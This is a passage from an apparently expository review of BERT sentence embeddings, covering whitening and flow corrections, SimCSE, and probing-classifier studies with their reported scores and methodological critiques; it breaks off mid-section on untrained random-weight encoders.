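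BERT-base's average score on the seven usual STS datasets rose from 63.7 to 69.6. The initial 63.7 is higher than the score for the last layer alone because it comes from averaging two layers. Li and colleagues describe these as the last two, but Su and colleagues got almost identical scores from the first and last, so both teams probably used the first and last.

The 69.6 comes from a flow trained on the sentences of the test datasets, without their ratings. A flow trained on sentences from entailment datasets reached only 65.4, and on the STS Benchmark it did slightly worse than using no flow. The flow therefore has to be trained on sentences like the ones it will be used on.

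The flow also made similarity depend less on surface wording. Li and colleagues correlated similarity scores with edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one sentence into the other. The correlation was −0.50 for BERT's original cosines, −0.28 after the flow and −0.25 for human ratings. "I like this restaurant" and "I dislike this restaurant" are one edit apart, so a measure that follows edit distance too closely will score them as too similar.

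Much simpler corrections achieve most of the flow's gain. In one comparison on the STS Benchmark, the uncorrected embeddings scored 47.3 and the flow raised this to 65.6. Standardising the embeddings gave 55.5, removing their ten strongest directions gave 60.4, and standardising and then removing six directions gave 63.5.

Whitening, which Su and colleagues proposed as a replacement for the flow, needs only a mean and a matrix. Write the sentence vectors as rows x₁, …, x_N, with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. The covariance matrix records how much each coordinate varies and how each pair of coordinates varies together. It factors as Σ = UΛUᵀ, where the columns of U are perpendicular directions and the diagonal matrix Λ holds the variance along each of them. The whitened vectors are

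x̃ᵢ = (xᵢ − μ)W, with W = UΛ^(−1/2)

Subtracting μ removes the shared component. Multiplying by U rotates the space so that the new coordinates are uncorrelated, and dividing each by its standard deviation gives it a variance of 1, so the new covariance, WᵀΣW, is the identity matrix. Standardisation rescales the original coordinates but leaves their correlations unchanged.

Whitening on the test datasets' sentences gave an average of 69.2, almost the same as the flow. Keeping only the 256 directions with the most variance raised the average to 69.9 and cut the vectors to a third of their original size. *WhiteningBERT* (2021) reports that whitening helped consistently across four pretrained models and seven datasets. More recently, *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) applies whitening to embeddings when choosing training examples for language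 models.

### SimCSE, which retrains the encoder

Gao, Yao and Chen (2021), in *SimCSE*, changed BERT's weights instead. In the version without labels, the encoder processes each sentence twice with dropout, which sets a random selection of the network's internal values to zero, so the two resulting vectors differ slightly. For a batch of N sentences, with zᵢ and zᵢ′ as the two vectors for sentence i, the loss is

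−log [ exp(cos(zᵢ, zᵢ′)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(zᵢ, zⱼ′)/τ) ]

The sum runs over all N sentences, and τ is a small constant that magnifies differences between cosines. If every cosine were the same, the fraction would be 1/N. To raise it above 1/N, the encoder has to give a sentence's two vectors a higher cosine with each other than with the vectors of other sentences. Training therefore pushes the vectors of unrelated sentences apart, which opposes the crowding. A second version uses labelled pairs to pull a sentence closer to one it entails and push it away from one that contradicts it.

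| Embedding (BERT-base) | Sentences used for fitting or training | BERT's weights | Average STS score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers averaged | none | unchanged | 63.7 |
| With flow | entailment datasets | unchanged | 65.4 |
| With flow | test datasets | unchanged | 69.6 |
| With whitening | entailment datasets | unchanged | 67.6 |
| With whitening | test datasets | unchanged | 69.2 |
| SimCSE without labels | single sentences | changed | 76.3 |
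| SimCSE with labels | entailment pairs | changed | 81.6 |

Only the rows with unchanged weights are direct evidence about the pretrained vectors. They show that up to about six points of the shortfall came from the way cosine was applied. Unsupervised SimCSE is indirect evidence. It was trained without labels marking which differently worded sentences mean the same thing, so much of its ability to match them probably came from pretraining.

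### Different vectors for the same sentence

Low cosines might be misleading, just as high ones can be. In *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, Nastase and Merlo (2025) computed three embeddings for each sentence: the average of its token vectors, the [CLS] vector, and the vector of one random token. They used frozen versions of BERT and its later relatives RoBERTa, DeBERTa and Electra. Their BERT was multilingual, so the results may not carry over exactly to the English model.

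They compared the three embeddings by cosine, first on 1,000 English sentences and then on sentences in five other languages. The average was very close to the random token in all four models, which they take as a sign that each token contains a lot of context. Some of this closeness comes from averaging itself. If every pair of tokens in a 20-token sentence has a cosine of 0.37, each token has a cosine of 0.63 with the average, whatever the vectors encode. The [CLS] vector was close to the average only in RoBERTa. It was quite different from the average in BERT and almost perpendicular to it in DeBERTa and Electra.

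Nastase and Merlo then trained linear classifiers on each kind of embedding for the 216 tasks of FlashHolmes, a benchmark of linguistic knowledge. The tasks cover morphology (word forms), syntax, semantics, discourse and reasoning. The embeddings differed most clearly on morphology and syntax.

| Model | Cosine of average and [CLS] | Morphology: average | Morphology: [CLS] | Morphology: random token | Syntax: average | Syntax: [CLS] |
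|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (multilingual) | fairly low | 0.706 | 0.698 | 0.559 | 0.752 | 0.705 |
| RoBERTa | high | 0.667 | 0.339 | 0.521 | 0.723 | 0.435 |
| DeBERTa | near 0 | 0.871 | 0.740 | 0.652 | 0.795 | 0.622 |
| Electra | near 0 | 0.904 | 0.878 | 0.696 | 0.819 | 0.774 |

Cosine similarity predicts these scores badly. Electra's two embeddings are nearly perpendicular but score almost equally well, while RoBERTa's two are similar but get very different scores. The random token's embedding is close to the average by cosine but scores much lower. Nastase and Merlo count both DeBERTa and Electra as cases of close performance, but DeBERTa's [CLS] vector scores 13 points lower in morphology and 17 lower in syntax, so Electra is the better example.

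The other three groups are less informative. For multilingual BERT, the average and the [CLS] vector scored 0.463 and 0.449 in semantics, 0.347 and 0.361 in discourse, and 0.466 each in reasoning. On many of these tasks, all three embeddings got the same score to three decimal places. One exception is predicting whether one sentence follows another, which BERT's [CLS] vector was pretrained to do. It scored 0.615 there, and the average scored 0.429.

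Two kinds of embedding could do equally well while encoding the information differently. To test this, Nastase and Merlo used 4,004 artificial English sentences with 14 structures. Each has a subject, up to two prepositional phrases and a verb phrase, with singular and plural varied. A network compresses a sentence's embedding from 768 numbers to five, then uses those five to produce an embedding that should match that of another sentence with the same structure. The correct sentence is one of eight candidates, and the other seven have different structures. Nastase and Merlo trained the network on one kind of embedding and tested it on another.

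For Electra, a network trained on averages scored an F1 of 0.999 on [CLS] vectors, and one trained on [CLS] vectors scored 0.971 on averages. For multilingual BERT the scores were 1.000 and 0.910, and for RoBERTa 0.943 and 0.793. For DeBERTa, the network scored at most 0.33 even when trained and tested on the same kind of embedding, so the test can't measure transfer there. In Electra, at least, the average and the [CLS] vector were nearly perpendicular but contained the same information about sentence structure in the same form.

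The vectors (10, 0, 1) and (0, 10, 1) have a cosine of 1/101, or about 0.01, but their third coordinates are identical. A classifier that learned to use the third coordinate of one would work on the other. Low cosine is therefore poor evidence that two vectors differ in content. The result is less of a problem for search, which compares the same kind of embedding for different sentences. A fixed offset between all [CLS] vectors and all averages would make the two kinds perpendicular without affecting comparisons within either kind.

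### Whether anisotropy is the cause

Anisotropic embeddings often work well in classification, which Nastase and Merlo call an apparent contradiction. There is no conflict for linear classifiers, which compute w · x + b, where w is a list of weights and b a constant. Adding the same vector c to every embedding only adds w · c to the result, and a different b can cancel that. With adjusted w and b, a linear classifier on the original vectors can also reproduce any linear classifier trained on fully whitened ones. Embeddings can therefore classify well even if anisotropy distorts their cosine similarities, and anisotropy is not a sign of missing information.

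Results with Euclidean distance raise a more serious doubt about whether a shared component is the main problem. Subtracting the same vector from two embeddings doesn't change the distance between them, so a shared component can't affect it. If that component were the main problem, Euclidean distance should have done clearly better than cosine on frozen BERT, but Reimers and Gurevych found roughly the same results with both. A single dominant coordinate doesn't explain this either. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed the most variable coordinate from BERT's last layer, the remaining ones still explained 99% of the variation in Euclidean distances between tokens. Pooled sentence embeddings might behave differently, but the problem seems to involve more than a shared component and one dominant coordinate. Unequal variation across many directions, which whitening also removes, is a more plausible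 cause.

Even complete whitening doesn't always help. On SICK-R, the dataset of relatedness ratings, Su and colleagues found that whitening on the dataset's own sentences lowered BERT-base's score from 63.8 to 60.6, even though the whitened vectors varied equally in every direction. Whitening must have shrunk some directions that were useful for judging relatedness or magnified some that were noise.

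Where whitening helps, it may do so by weighting shared words better. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which the strongest directions of older word embeddings were related to word frequency. Shrinking such directions would reduce the influence of common words, much as weighting tokens by rarity does. Rarity weighting alone greatly raised the STS scores of averaged random token vectors, which contain no information about meaning beyond which words occur. Whitening those random averages too would be a useful control. If they gained as much as BERT's vectors do, the six-point gain would be evidence about word frequency, and other tests would be needed to show hidden meaning in BERT's vectors.

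## What probing classifiers find in the vectors

Probes are small classifiers that researchers train on a frozen encoder's embeddings. They can succeed on vectors that cosine similarity handles badly. Probes trained on BERT's vectors can predict the tense of the main verb, whether the subject is singular or plural, and often whether two words have been swapped. These properties are mostly grammatical, and even together they give little information about what the sentence says.

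### How a probe works

To find out whether BERT's [CLS] vector contains the tense of the main verb, researchers start with sentences already labelled "past" or "present". They run each sentence through BERT with its weights frozen and keep only the vector x, which has 768 numbers. The simplest probe, logistic regression, estimates the probability of "past" as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · x + b)))

where w is a list of 768 weights and b is a constant. Training adjusts these 769 numbers to bring p close to 1 for the past-tense sentences and close to 0 for the others. The researchers then give the probe the vectors of new sentences and count how often it is right.

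If a property has more than two possible values, the probe has a separate set of weights for each one. A slightly more powerful probe adds a layer of hidden units between the embedding and the answer. Conneau and colleagues used 50 to 200 units in this layer.

Each probe had 100,000 training sentences and 10,000 separate test sentences. For tense, a form such as "walked" that is the main verb of a training sentence is never the main verb of a test sentence, so a probe can't succeed by memorising a list of past-tense verbs.

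### The ten SentEval tasks

Conneau and colleagues designed ten probing tasks, which researchers usually run with the SentEval toolkit. The tasks use sentences of 5 to 28 words from a large collection of books. An automatic parser supplied the grammatical labels.

| Group | Task | What the probe predicts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | Sentence length | which of six length ranges the sentence falls into | 7 words and 25 words get different labels |
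| Surface | Word content | which one of 1,000 listed words it contains | "candle" in "The candle went out" |
| Syntactic | Swapped words | whether someone swapped two neighbouring words | "What you are doing out there?" |
| Syntactic | Tree depth | how many levels its grammatical tree has | "the lock on the door of the house" has more levels than "the lock" |
| Syntactic | Top constituents | the sequence of its largest phrases | "Then" + "very dark gray letters on a black screen" + "appeared" |
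| Semantic | Tense | past or present main verb | "She walked home" is past |
| Semantic | Subject number | singular or plural subject | "The dogs chased a cat" has a plural subject |
| Semantic | Object number | singular or plural object | "The dogs chased a cat" has a singular object |
| Semantic | Odd word out | whether someone replaced a noun or verb | "real or a spoonful", originally "real or a ploy" |
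| Semantic | Swapped clauses | whether someone reversed two joined clauses | "I can still feel each one, but they might be only memories" |

The "semantic" tasks test little of a sentence's meaning. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" are both in the past tense, with a singular subject and a singular object, so a vector could encode all three properties without recording who bit whom. Conneau and colleagues call the boundary between their syntactic and semantic tasks somewhat arbitrary.

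A probe can also guess tense and number from the rest of the sentence. Verbs in a sentence tend to share a tense, and in 95.2% of the test sentences the main verb has the majority tense. The majority number matches the subject's in 75.9% of sentences and the object's in 78.7%. A probe can therefore do well on tense by detecting that most of the verbs are in the past tense, without identifying the main one. With averaged fastText vectors, which ignore context as word2vec's do, accuracy on tense reached 89.1%.

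The odd-word task is harder to solve this way, because Conneau and colleagues chose replacements that appear beside the neighboring words about as often as the originals do. But some of the altered sentences still make sense, such as one in which a man "pulled out the large round onion" instead of a cork. When people judged which sentences were acceptable, their majority verdicts matched the labels only 81.2% of the time. Even a perfect score would show only that a classifier can tell from the vector whether the words fit together, which doesn't require the vector to capture what the sentence says.

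### BERT's [CLS] vector, layer by layer

Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019), in *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, ran all ten tasks on BERT-base, using the [CLS] vector from each of the 12 layers. The table compares their results with Conneau and colleagues' figures for averaged fastText vectors and for always giving the most common answer.

| Task | Most common answer | Averaged fastText | [CLS], best layer | [CLS], last layer |
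|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | 20.0 | 66.6 | 96.2 (layer 3) | 69.5 |
| Word content | 0.5 | 91.6 | 69.8 (layer 4) | 49.1 |
| Swapped words | 50.0 | 50.8 | 87.0 (layer 9) | 86.4 |
| Tree depth | 17.9 | 37.1 | 41.3 (layer 6) | 34.7 |
| Top constituents | 5.0 | 68.1 | 84.1 (layer 7) | 76.5 |
| Tense | 50.0 | 89.1 | 90.0 (layer 9) | 89.5 |
| Subject number | 50.0 | 82.1 | 88.1 (layer 6) | 84.0 |
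| Object number | 50.0 | 79.8 | 82.2 (layer 7) | 78.7 |
| Odd word out | 50.0 | 54.2 | 65.2 (layer 12) | 65.2 |
| Swapped clauses | 50.0 | 54.8 | 78.7 (layer 9) | 74.9 |

Apart from sentence length, BERT's biggest gains over averaged word vectors are in detecting swapped words and swapped clauses, where an average that ignores word order scores little better than chance. BERT also gains 16 points on top constituents and 11 on the odd word. It gains less than one point on tense and is far behind on word content. The [CLS] vector therefore contains information about word order and context that averages of older word vectors lack, but it preserves little information about which words the sentence contained.

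The results for swapped words and clauses may slightly overstate BERT's ability. The sentences come from a book corpus that was also part of BERT's pretraining data, so BERT may have been trained on the intact sentences but not the altered ones.

The [CLS] vector is the same for every sentence when it enters the first layer, and only self-attention can add information about the other words. This probably explains why the word-content score is just 24.9 after one layer and rises to 69.8 after four. The word-content score then falls, and the sentence-length score drops by more than 26 points between layers 3 and 12.

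Jawahar and colleagues conclude that BERT represents surface features in its lower layers, syntax in the middle and semantics at the top. Their scores support the claim about surface features better than the other two. Subject and object number are classed as semantic tasks, but their scores peak in layers 6 and 7, as do those for the syntactic tasks of tree depth and top constituents. Tense scores stay between 89.5 and 90.0 from layer 5 to layer 12. Only the odd-word task clearly scores highest in the top layer.

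Some of the scores can't rise much further. A linguist checked a sample of 200 sentences and found that the parser had labelled the tense correctly in 85% of them. A probe that always gave the true tense would score about 85, so BERT's 90.0 suggests that its probe reproduces some of the parser's mistakes. The corresponding ceilings for subject number and top constituents are 88 and 84, and BERT reaches both.

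BERT has room for improvement on other tasks, and older encoders had already done better on some of them. A recurrent network that Conneau and colleagues trained to translate English into German scored 52.3 on tree depth, 89.5 on object number and 73.4 on the odd word, well above BERT's best on all three. The [CLS] vector's lower scores therefore don't show that a single vector lacks room for this information.

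Jawahar and colleagues also tested how the [CLS] vector combines the words of a sentence. They trained a model to approximate it from context-free word vectors and a "role" for each word:

v ≈ M Σᵢ (fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ)

Here fᵢ is the vector of word i, rᵢ is the vector of its role, ⊗ multiplies every entry of one by every entry of the other, and M is a matrix that converts the sum to BERT's 768 numbers. The role can be the word's position counted from the left, its place in the grammatical tree, or a single role shared by all words, which discards word order. If one kind of role gives a closer approximation than another, BERT probably combines words in a way more like that kind.

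In layers 5 to 12, roles from the grammatical tree gave the smallest error. In the last layer, the mean squared error was 0.0278 with tree roles, 0.0305 with positions from the left and 0.0348 with no order. Roles from random trees gave 0.0340, so the improvement depends on using the correct tree. The error with tree roles was only about 9% lower than with simple positions, so the vectors are better described as tending toward a tree-like structure than as storing a parse tree.

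### Phrase patterns and constructions

In *Tracking linguistic information in transformer-based sentence embeddings through targeted sparsification*, Nastase and Merlo (2024) trained a network to recognise a sentence's sequence of phrases from its [CLS] vector. The network, which compresses the vector to five numbers, reached an F1 score of 0.997. This was an earlier version of their 2025 experiment with 14 artificial sentence structures.

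They then restricted the network so that each region of the embedding could influence only one of the five numbers. The score fell only to 0.977, so they conclude that specific regions of the embedding, rather than the embedding as a whole, encode the phrases.

These results come from Electra, a relative of BERT trained on a different task. The evidence for BERT comes from the 2025 repetition, in which the multilingual version scored similarly high. Nastase and Merlo also found in that repetition that the vector of a random token did even better than [CLS].

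Each of the 14 structures has a subject, up to two prepositional phrases, and a verb that agrees with the subject. The subject and each phrase can be singular or plural, which gives 2 × (1 + 2 + 4) = 14 combinations. To tell them apart, a network only has to count the phrases and read up to three singular or plural markings in order. Citing experiments in several languages, Nastase and Merlo accept that sentence embeddings contain clues such as phrase boundaries and grammatical number, from which a network can assemble the structure, rather than the structure as an abstraction.

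Their network is also more complex than a linear probe. It first arranges the 768 numbers in a 32 × 24 grid and applies 40 pattern detectors to it, so its success is weaker evidence that the structure is easy to extract.

A companion study, *Are there identifiable structural parts in the sentence embedding whole?* (Nastase and Merlo, 2024), comes closer to testing meaning because it also uses puzzles that depend on semantic roles (who acts and what the action affects). Nastase and Merlo report that sentence embeddings contain information about phrases and their properties, including the properties needed to solve these puzzles.

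Liu and Wu (2026), in *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT*, studied English BERT with sentences from real fiction. They collected 200 examples each of four sentence patterns:

- resultative: "She painted the wall red"
- caused motion: "He pushed the cart into the garage"
- ditransitive: "She gave him a book"
- "way" construction: "He fought his way to the top"

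These patterns contribute some meaning of their own. The ditransitive, for instance, usually describes a transfer from one person to another.

Liu and Wu trained linear probes to identify the pattern from the [CLS] vector or from the vector of a single word, such as the verb or object. The four patterns were equally common, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The probes' accuracy was near 25% in layer 1 and above 90% in every later layer, and probes using [CLS] or the verb often scored above 95%. Distances between the [CLS] vectors separated the four patterns best in layer 4.

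The jump between layers 1 and 2 is suspicious. The object in the fourth pattern is always the word "way", so a probe that detected only this word would classify all 200 of that pattern's sentences correctly. Guessing among the other three patterns would add about 200 more, for a total of 50%. BERT's input vectors already identify each word, so it is hard to see why a probe on the object would score near 25% after one layer. The high scores in later layers are more plausible, but they may depend partly on individual words. One of the two searches that produced the ditransitive examples required a pronoun after the verb. Liu and Wu did not report how well a probe would do from the words alone.

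Among content words, the verb also seems to matter most to the [CLS] vector. *Picking BERT's Brain* (2020) compares how similar sentences are by their [CLS] vectors with how similar they are by the GloVe vector of a single word, such as the verb, the subject or an adjective. The verb gave the closest match. This method trains no classifier, so it measures what most affects the similarities between vectors rather than everything a probe could extract.

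### Why results for single words don't carry over

Much of the best-known evidence about BERT and grammar concerns word vectors rather than sentence vectors. In *Investigating semantic subspaces of Transformer sentence embeddings through linear structural probing*, Nikolaev and Padó (2023) say earlier work focused overwhelmingly on words.

The most famous example is Hewitt and Manning's structural probe, which Stanford NLP's *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* explains. A parse tree links the words of a sentence, and the distance d(i, j) between two words is the number of links on the path between them. In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", "store" stands next to "was", but "chef" is closer to it in the tree. The probe is a matrix B, trained so that

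‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ d(i, j)

for the token vectors hᵢ and hⱼ. Joining the words that are closest after this transformation produces a tree that resembles the one a linguist would draw. For BERT-large, the examples come from layer 16.

This probe needs a separate vector for every word, and averaging those vectors can lose the distances between them. Suppose the two words of a sentence have the vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Their mean is (0, 0) and their squared distance is 4. The vectors (3, 0) and (−3, 0) have the same mean but a squared distance of 36, so the distance can't be recovered from the mean. Finding a tree in the token vectors therefore doesn't prove that the pooled vector contains one.

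Information does survive averaging if every token stores it in the same way. For a linear probe with weights w and constant b, the result for the mean m is the average of the results for the tokens:

w · m + b = (1/n) Σᵢ (w · hᵢ + b)

If the same probe is right about every token in a sentence, it must also be right about the mean of their vectors. Liu and Wu's finding that many different words reveal the sentence pattern is therefore encouraging, but they trained a separate probe for each type of word, and those probes may have relied on different coordinates.

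Jawahar and colleagues also tested single words. They masked the verb and trained a probe on its vector to predict whether the verb should be singular or plural. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the singular "cabinet" stands between the plural subject and its verb. With layer 8 vectors, the probe scored 95.7 when no such misleading noun intervened, 75.7 with one and 45.5 with four, which is worse than guessing. Jawahar and colleagues also cite earlier work in which BERT itself handled agreement surprisingly well, so the probe may be responsible for the low scores. Still, one would expect this pattern from a probe that goes by whether most of the nouns are singular or plural, a shortcut also available in the SentEval number tasks.

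*Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?* (2026) tests whether BERT's token vectors distinguish the elements of a story. Bei, Chun and colleagues labelled 5,088 words and short phrases from the first five chapters of *Pride and Prejudice* as character, time, space, causality or "others". A linear probe on BERT's last layer was 94% accurate, against 47% for a probe trained on random vectors.

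That comparison overstates the difference. Because 70% of the items are labelled "others", a classifier that always gave that answer would score 70%. The random vectors also differed for each occurrence of a word, so the control probe couldn't identify "he" or "yesterday". Pronouns make up 60% of the character items, and Bei and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to compare BERT with a classifier given only each word's part of speech. Their whole dataset has 25 causality items, and 11 of them are the word "for". The study gives some evidence that BERT's token vectors encode whether a word refers to a person or a time, but hardly any that they represent causation. It did not test sentence vectors.

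*Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations* (2025) reports that linear probes can predict parts of speech and grammatical relations from the vectors of three newer encoders trained to produce sentence embeddings. More complex probes were only slightly more accurate. Both kinds of probe again used the token vectors before pooling, so the results apply to those vectors rather than to the sentence embeddings.

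### What pooling and further training change

The choice of pooling greatly affects the scores of pooled vectors. *Universal Text Representation from BERT* compares the [CLS] vector with the separator token's vector, the mean of the token vectors, and their maximum in each coordinate. The study gives each score as a percentage of the best model's score on the same task, then averages these percentages by group. The first four rows of the table are averages over BERT's layers.

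| Vector | Surface | Syntactic | Semantic | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS] | 45.6 | 78.2 | 90.3 | 34.1 |
| Separator token | 42.8 | 72.2 | 86.7 | 13.0 |
| Maximum | 47.3 | 75.7 | 89.5 | 80.7 |
| Mean | 78.9 | 86.0 | 93.7 | 84.5 |
| Mean, top layer only | 66.3 | 89.5 | 97.0 | 82.2 |
| Mean, top and bottom layers joined | 87.4 | 94.1 | 97.4 | 90.6 |
| Mean, top layer, after fine-tuning on entailment | 61.1 | 85.9 | 95.9 | 97.6 |
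| Averaged GloVe | 72.1 | 71.0 | 84.6 | 76.7 |

These percentages can make a weak result look strong. If the best model gets 65% on a task with two answers, random guessing (50%) scores 77 on this scale. Comparisons between rows are more useful. The mean beats [CLS] in every group, by the widest margin on surface information and similarity. Joining the means of the top and bottom layers end to end restores most of the surface information that the top layer lacks, but doubles the vector's length. Adding a hidden layer to the probe made no significant difference, so a linear probe could recover most of what the probes found.

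Fine-tuning on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labeled for entailment, raised the similarity score by 15 points but lowered all three probing scores. An encoder can therefore get better at judging similarity while grammatical information becomes slightly harder to recover from its vectors.

A more recent comparison supports the same conclusion. Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher (2026), in *Know Yourself and Know Your Neighbour*, ran eight of the ten tasks on several encoders, including RoBERTa and a version of SimCSE that started from RoBERTa. They also tested SBERT-WK, which they describe as deriving a sentence vector from BERT without an extra training task.

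| Task | Averaged GloVe | Averaged RoBERTa | SimCSE | SBERT-WK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | 59.4 | 82.1 | 58.7 | 92.4 |
| Word content | 86.7 | 62.6 | 60.8 | 77.5 |
| Tree depth | 34.8 | 42.9 | 28.9 | 45.4 |
| Top constituents | 65.5 | 75.0 | 56.7 | 79.2 |
| Tense | 84.3 | 87.6 | 86.8 | 88.9 |
| Object number | 74.7 | 84.2 | 78.7 | 84.5 |
| Swapped clauses | 54.7 | 73.2 | 60.0 | 71.9 |

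SimCSE is much better than frozen encoders at judging similarity, but it scores below plain averaged RoBERTa on every task here, and below GloVe on tree depth and top constituents. Its usual sentence vector is [CLS] rather than the mean, so pooling may account for part of the gap. But an encoder trained to place paraphrases together has little need to preserve the depth of a parse tree.

Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher report that BERT itself scores 61% on word content with the mean and 50% with [CLS], close to the 49.1% that Jawahar and colleagues found in the last layer. They treat word content as an outlier and leave it out of their averages, partly because its 1,000 possible answers make overfitting more likely. Leaving it out also favours their own encoders, which build a sentence vector by following a parse tree and score only 25 to 44% on it. Word content deserves more attention, because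 when Conneau and colleagues compared more than 40 kinds of embedding, it was the only probing task whose scores rose with performance on every practical task they tried, from classifying reviews to judging similarity.

At face value, these accuracies support using the mean rather than [CLS] to extract information from frozen BERT with a simple classifier. Sentence length and individual words are easiest to read from the lower layers. The main phrases, and whether the subject is singular or plural, are easiest to read from about layers 5 to 9. Tense is about equally accessible from layer 5 upwards, and signs of an out-of-place word are strongest at the top. These layer numbers come from probes on [CLS], so the best layers for the mean may be different.

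## What a successful probe does and does not prove

If a probe predicts tense correctly for 90% of sentences, then tense can be worked out from the vector. The score doesn't show how much of the computation the probe did, whether an untrained encoder would have done as well, or whether BERT ever uses the information. Researchers have studied these questions experimentally, though mostly with word vectors or encoders other than BERT.

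### Probes that learn the task themselves

A probe learns from labelled examples, so a powerful one may succeed by memorising which words go with which labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise. Their real task was to predict a word's part of speech from its vector, choosing among 45 tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary one random tag, so if "ran" drew "adjective", it counted as an adjective in every sentence. Knowledge of grammar doesn't help with this task, so the probe has to recognise each word from its vector and memorise its tag.

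A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. The vectors came from the first layer of ELMo, a recurrent language model released shortly before BERT.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

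The large hidden layer gained 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 on the random ones, so nearly all its extra capacity went into memorising. On a harder task, finding the word that each word attaches to in the parse tree, a probe with a large hidden layer scored slightly higher on the random version (93.0) than on the real one (92.3).

Selectivity can also change how layers compare. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer simply because words are easier to identify from it. Small differences in accuracy between BERT's layers could have the same cause.

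A probe is less likely to succeed by memorising words on the SentEval tasks for tense and number, which use different target words for training and testing. A control for sentence embeddings also needs a different design. If every sentence got its own random label, a probe could learn nothing that applied to new sentences, so its score on the control would always be reassuringly low. The control has to test for a shortcut that the probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for vectors taken from language models at successive reasoning steps. One of its controls shuffles the real labels among vectors from the same position. All 50 probes in the main comparison did better on the real labels, so position alone can't explain their scores.

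Selectivity is still a standard check, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, recommends it. But a high control score can come from information in the vector rather than from the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that its prompting-based probe scored 74.48% on random tags, although it was the most selective in another of the paper's tests. A random tag depends only on the word, and the vector identifies the word, so the vector contains what the control task requires.

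### Counting bits instead of correct answers

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how hard it is for a probe to reach its accuracy. Suppose Alice has vectors and their labels, Bob has only the vectors, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that gives the correct label a probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. That is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and about 0.15 bits at p = 0.9.

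Bob doesn't have the probe at the start, so the total must include the cost of conveying it. In the version that is easier to implement, Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without a probe. Both then train the same probe on those labels and use it to encode the next batch, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. With K possible labels and t₁ labels in the first batch, the total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(batch i + 1)

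where pᵢ is the probability that the probe trained on the first i batches gives to the correct labels of the next one. L is small only if the probe learns quickly from few examples. A second version counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, and it gave similar results.

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with a probe that had two hidden layers. On ELMo's input layer, which doesn't use context, accuracy was higher for the random tags (96.3%) than for the real ones (93.7%). The description length was correctly shorter for the real tags, at 173 kilobits compared with 302 for the random ones. On the next layer, accuracy was 91.9% for the random tags and 97.5% for the real ones, and the description lengths were 515 and 96 kilobits. They also tried ten probe designs on the input layer. Accuracy was higher for the random tags with eight of them, but the description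 length was never shorter for the random tags.

This comes close to measuring whether a simple probe can extract the information, and it penalises large probes but still allows them to be used. Similar figures for BERT's pooled vectors would be more useful than further accuracy scores.

### The argument from information theory

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the preference for simple probes. If probing is supposed to measure how much information a vector R holds about a property T, the natural quantity is their mutual information:

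I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the property, in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once you know the vector. An imperfect probe overestimates the remaining uncertainty, so the most accurate probe gives the best estimate, however complex it is. Pimentel and colleagues also see no reason to penalise memorisation, since learning words is part of learning a language.

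Their argument then turns against probing itself. The data-processing inequality states that no function c can add information:

I(T; R) ≥ I(T; c(R))

BERT computes its vectors from the sentence S, so they can't hold more information about T than S does. If no two sentences get the same vectors, the sentence can in principle be recovered from them, and the inequality also holds in the other direction. Therefore

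I(T; BERT(S)) = I(T; S)

If BERT gives every sentence a different vector, its vectors hold exactly as much information about syntax as the sentences do, and no probe is needed to show this. That assumption is mild, and the evidence for it comes from work on recovering text from embeddings.

The theorem concerns the full sequence of token vectors. Pooling applies one more function to them, so their mean m satisfies I(T; S) ≥ I(T; m). The mean loses information about tense only if a past-tense and a present-tense sentence have exactly the same mean, which should almost never happen in exact arithmetic. In this sense, finding information about tense in a pooled vector is not a discovery.

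The usual reply is that probing measures how easily the information can be extracted. Pimentel and colleagues agree that this is a better goal, but object that nobody had properly defined ease of extraction. The number of layers in a probe is a poor definition, because one hidden layer can compute almost anything if it is wide enough. Voita and Titov's description length is one possible definition.

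Pimentel and colleagues' own experiments show why ease of extraction matters. They compared multilingual BERT with context-free fastText vectors in eleven languages, using the best probes they could train. In theory, BERT's vector for a word should contain at least as much information about its part of speech as the word alone, yet the estimates were higher for BERT in only five languages. The probes couldn't learn to extract all of that information from the training data available.

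On grammatical relations such as subject and object, BERT led in all eleven languages, by at most 12%. That figure understates BERT's advantage because it is a share of the total uncertainty. In English, the total was 4.48 bits, of which the fastText vectors left 1.00 bit unexplained and BERT left 0.45. BERT therefore removed more than half of the uncertainty that the words alone had left.

### Encoders with random weights

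An untrained network can also pass on information about its input. In *No Training Required*, Wieting and Kiela (2019) built sentence encoders from pretrained word vectors and random weights that they never trained. The simplest encoder multiplies each word's 300-number vector by a random matrix to get 4,096 numbers, then pools the results. Others are recurrent networks, which can register word order.

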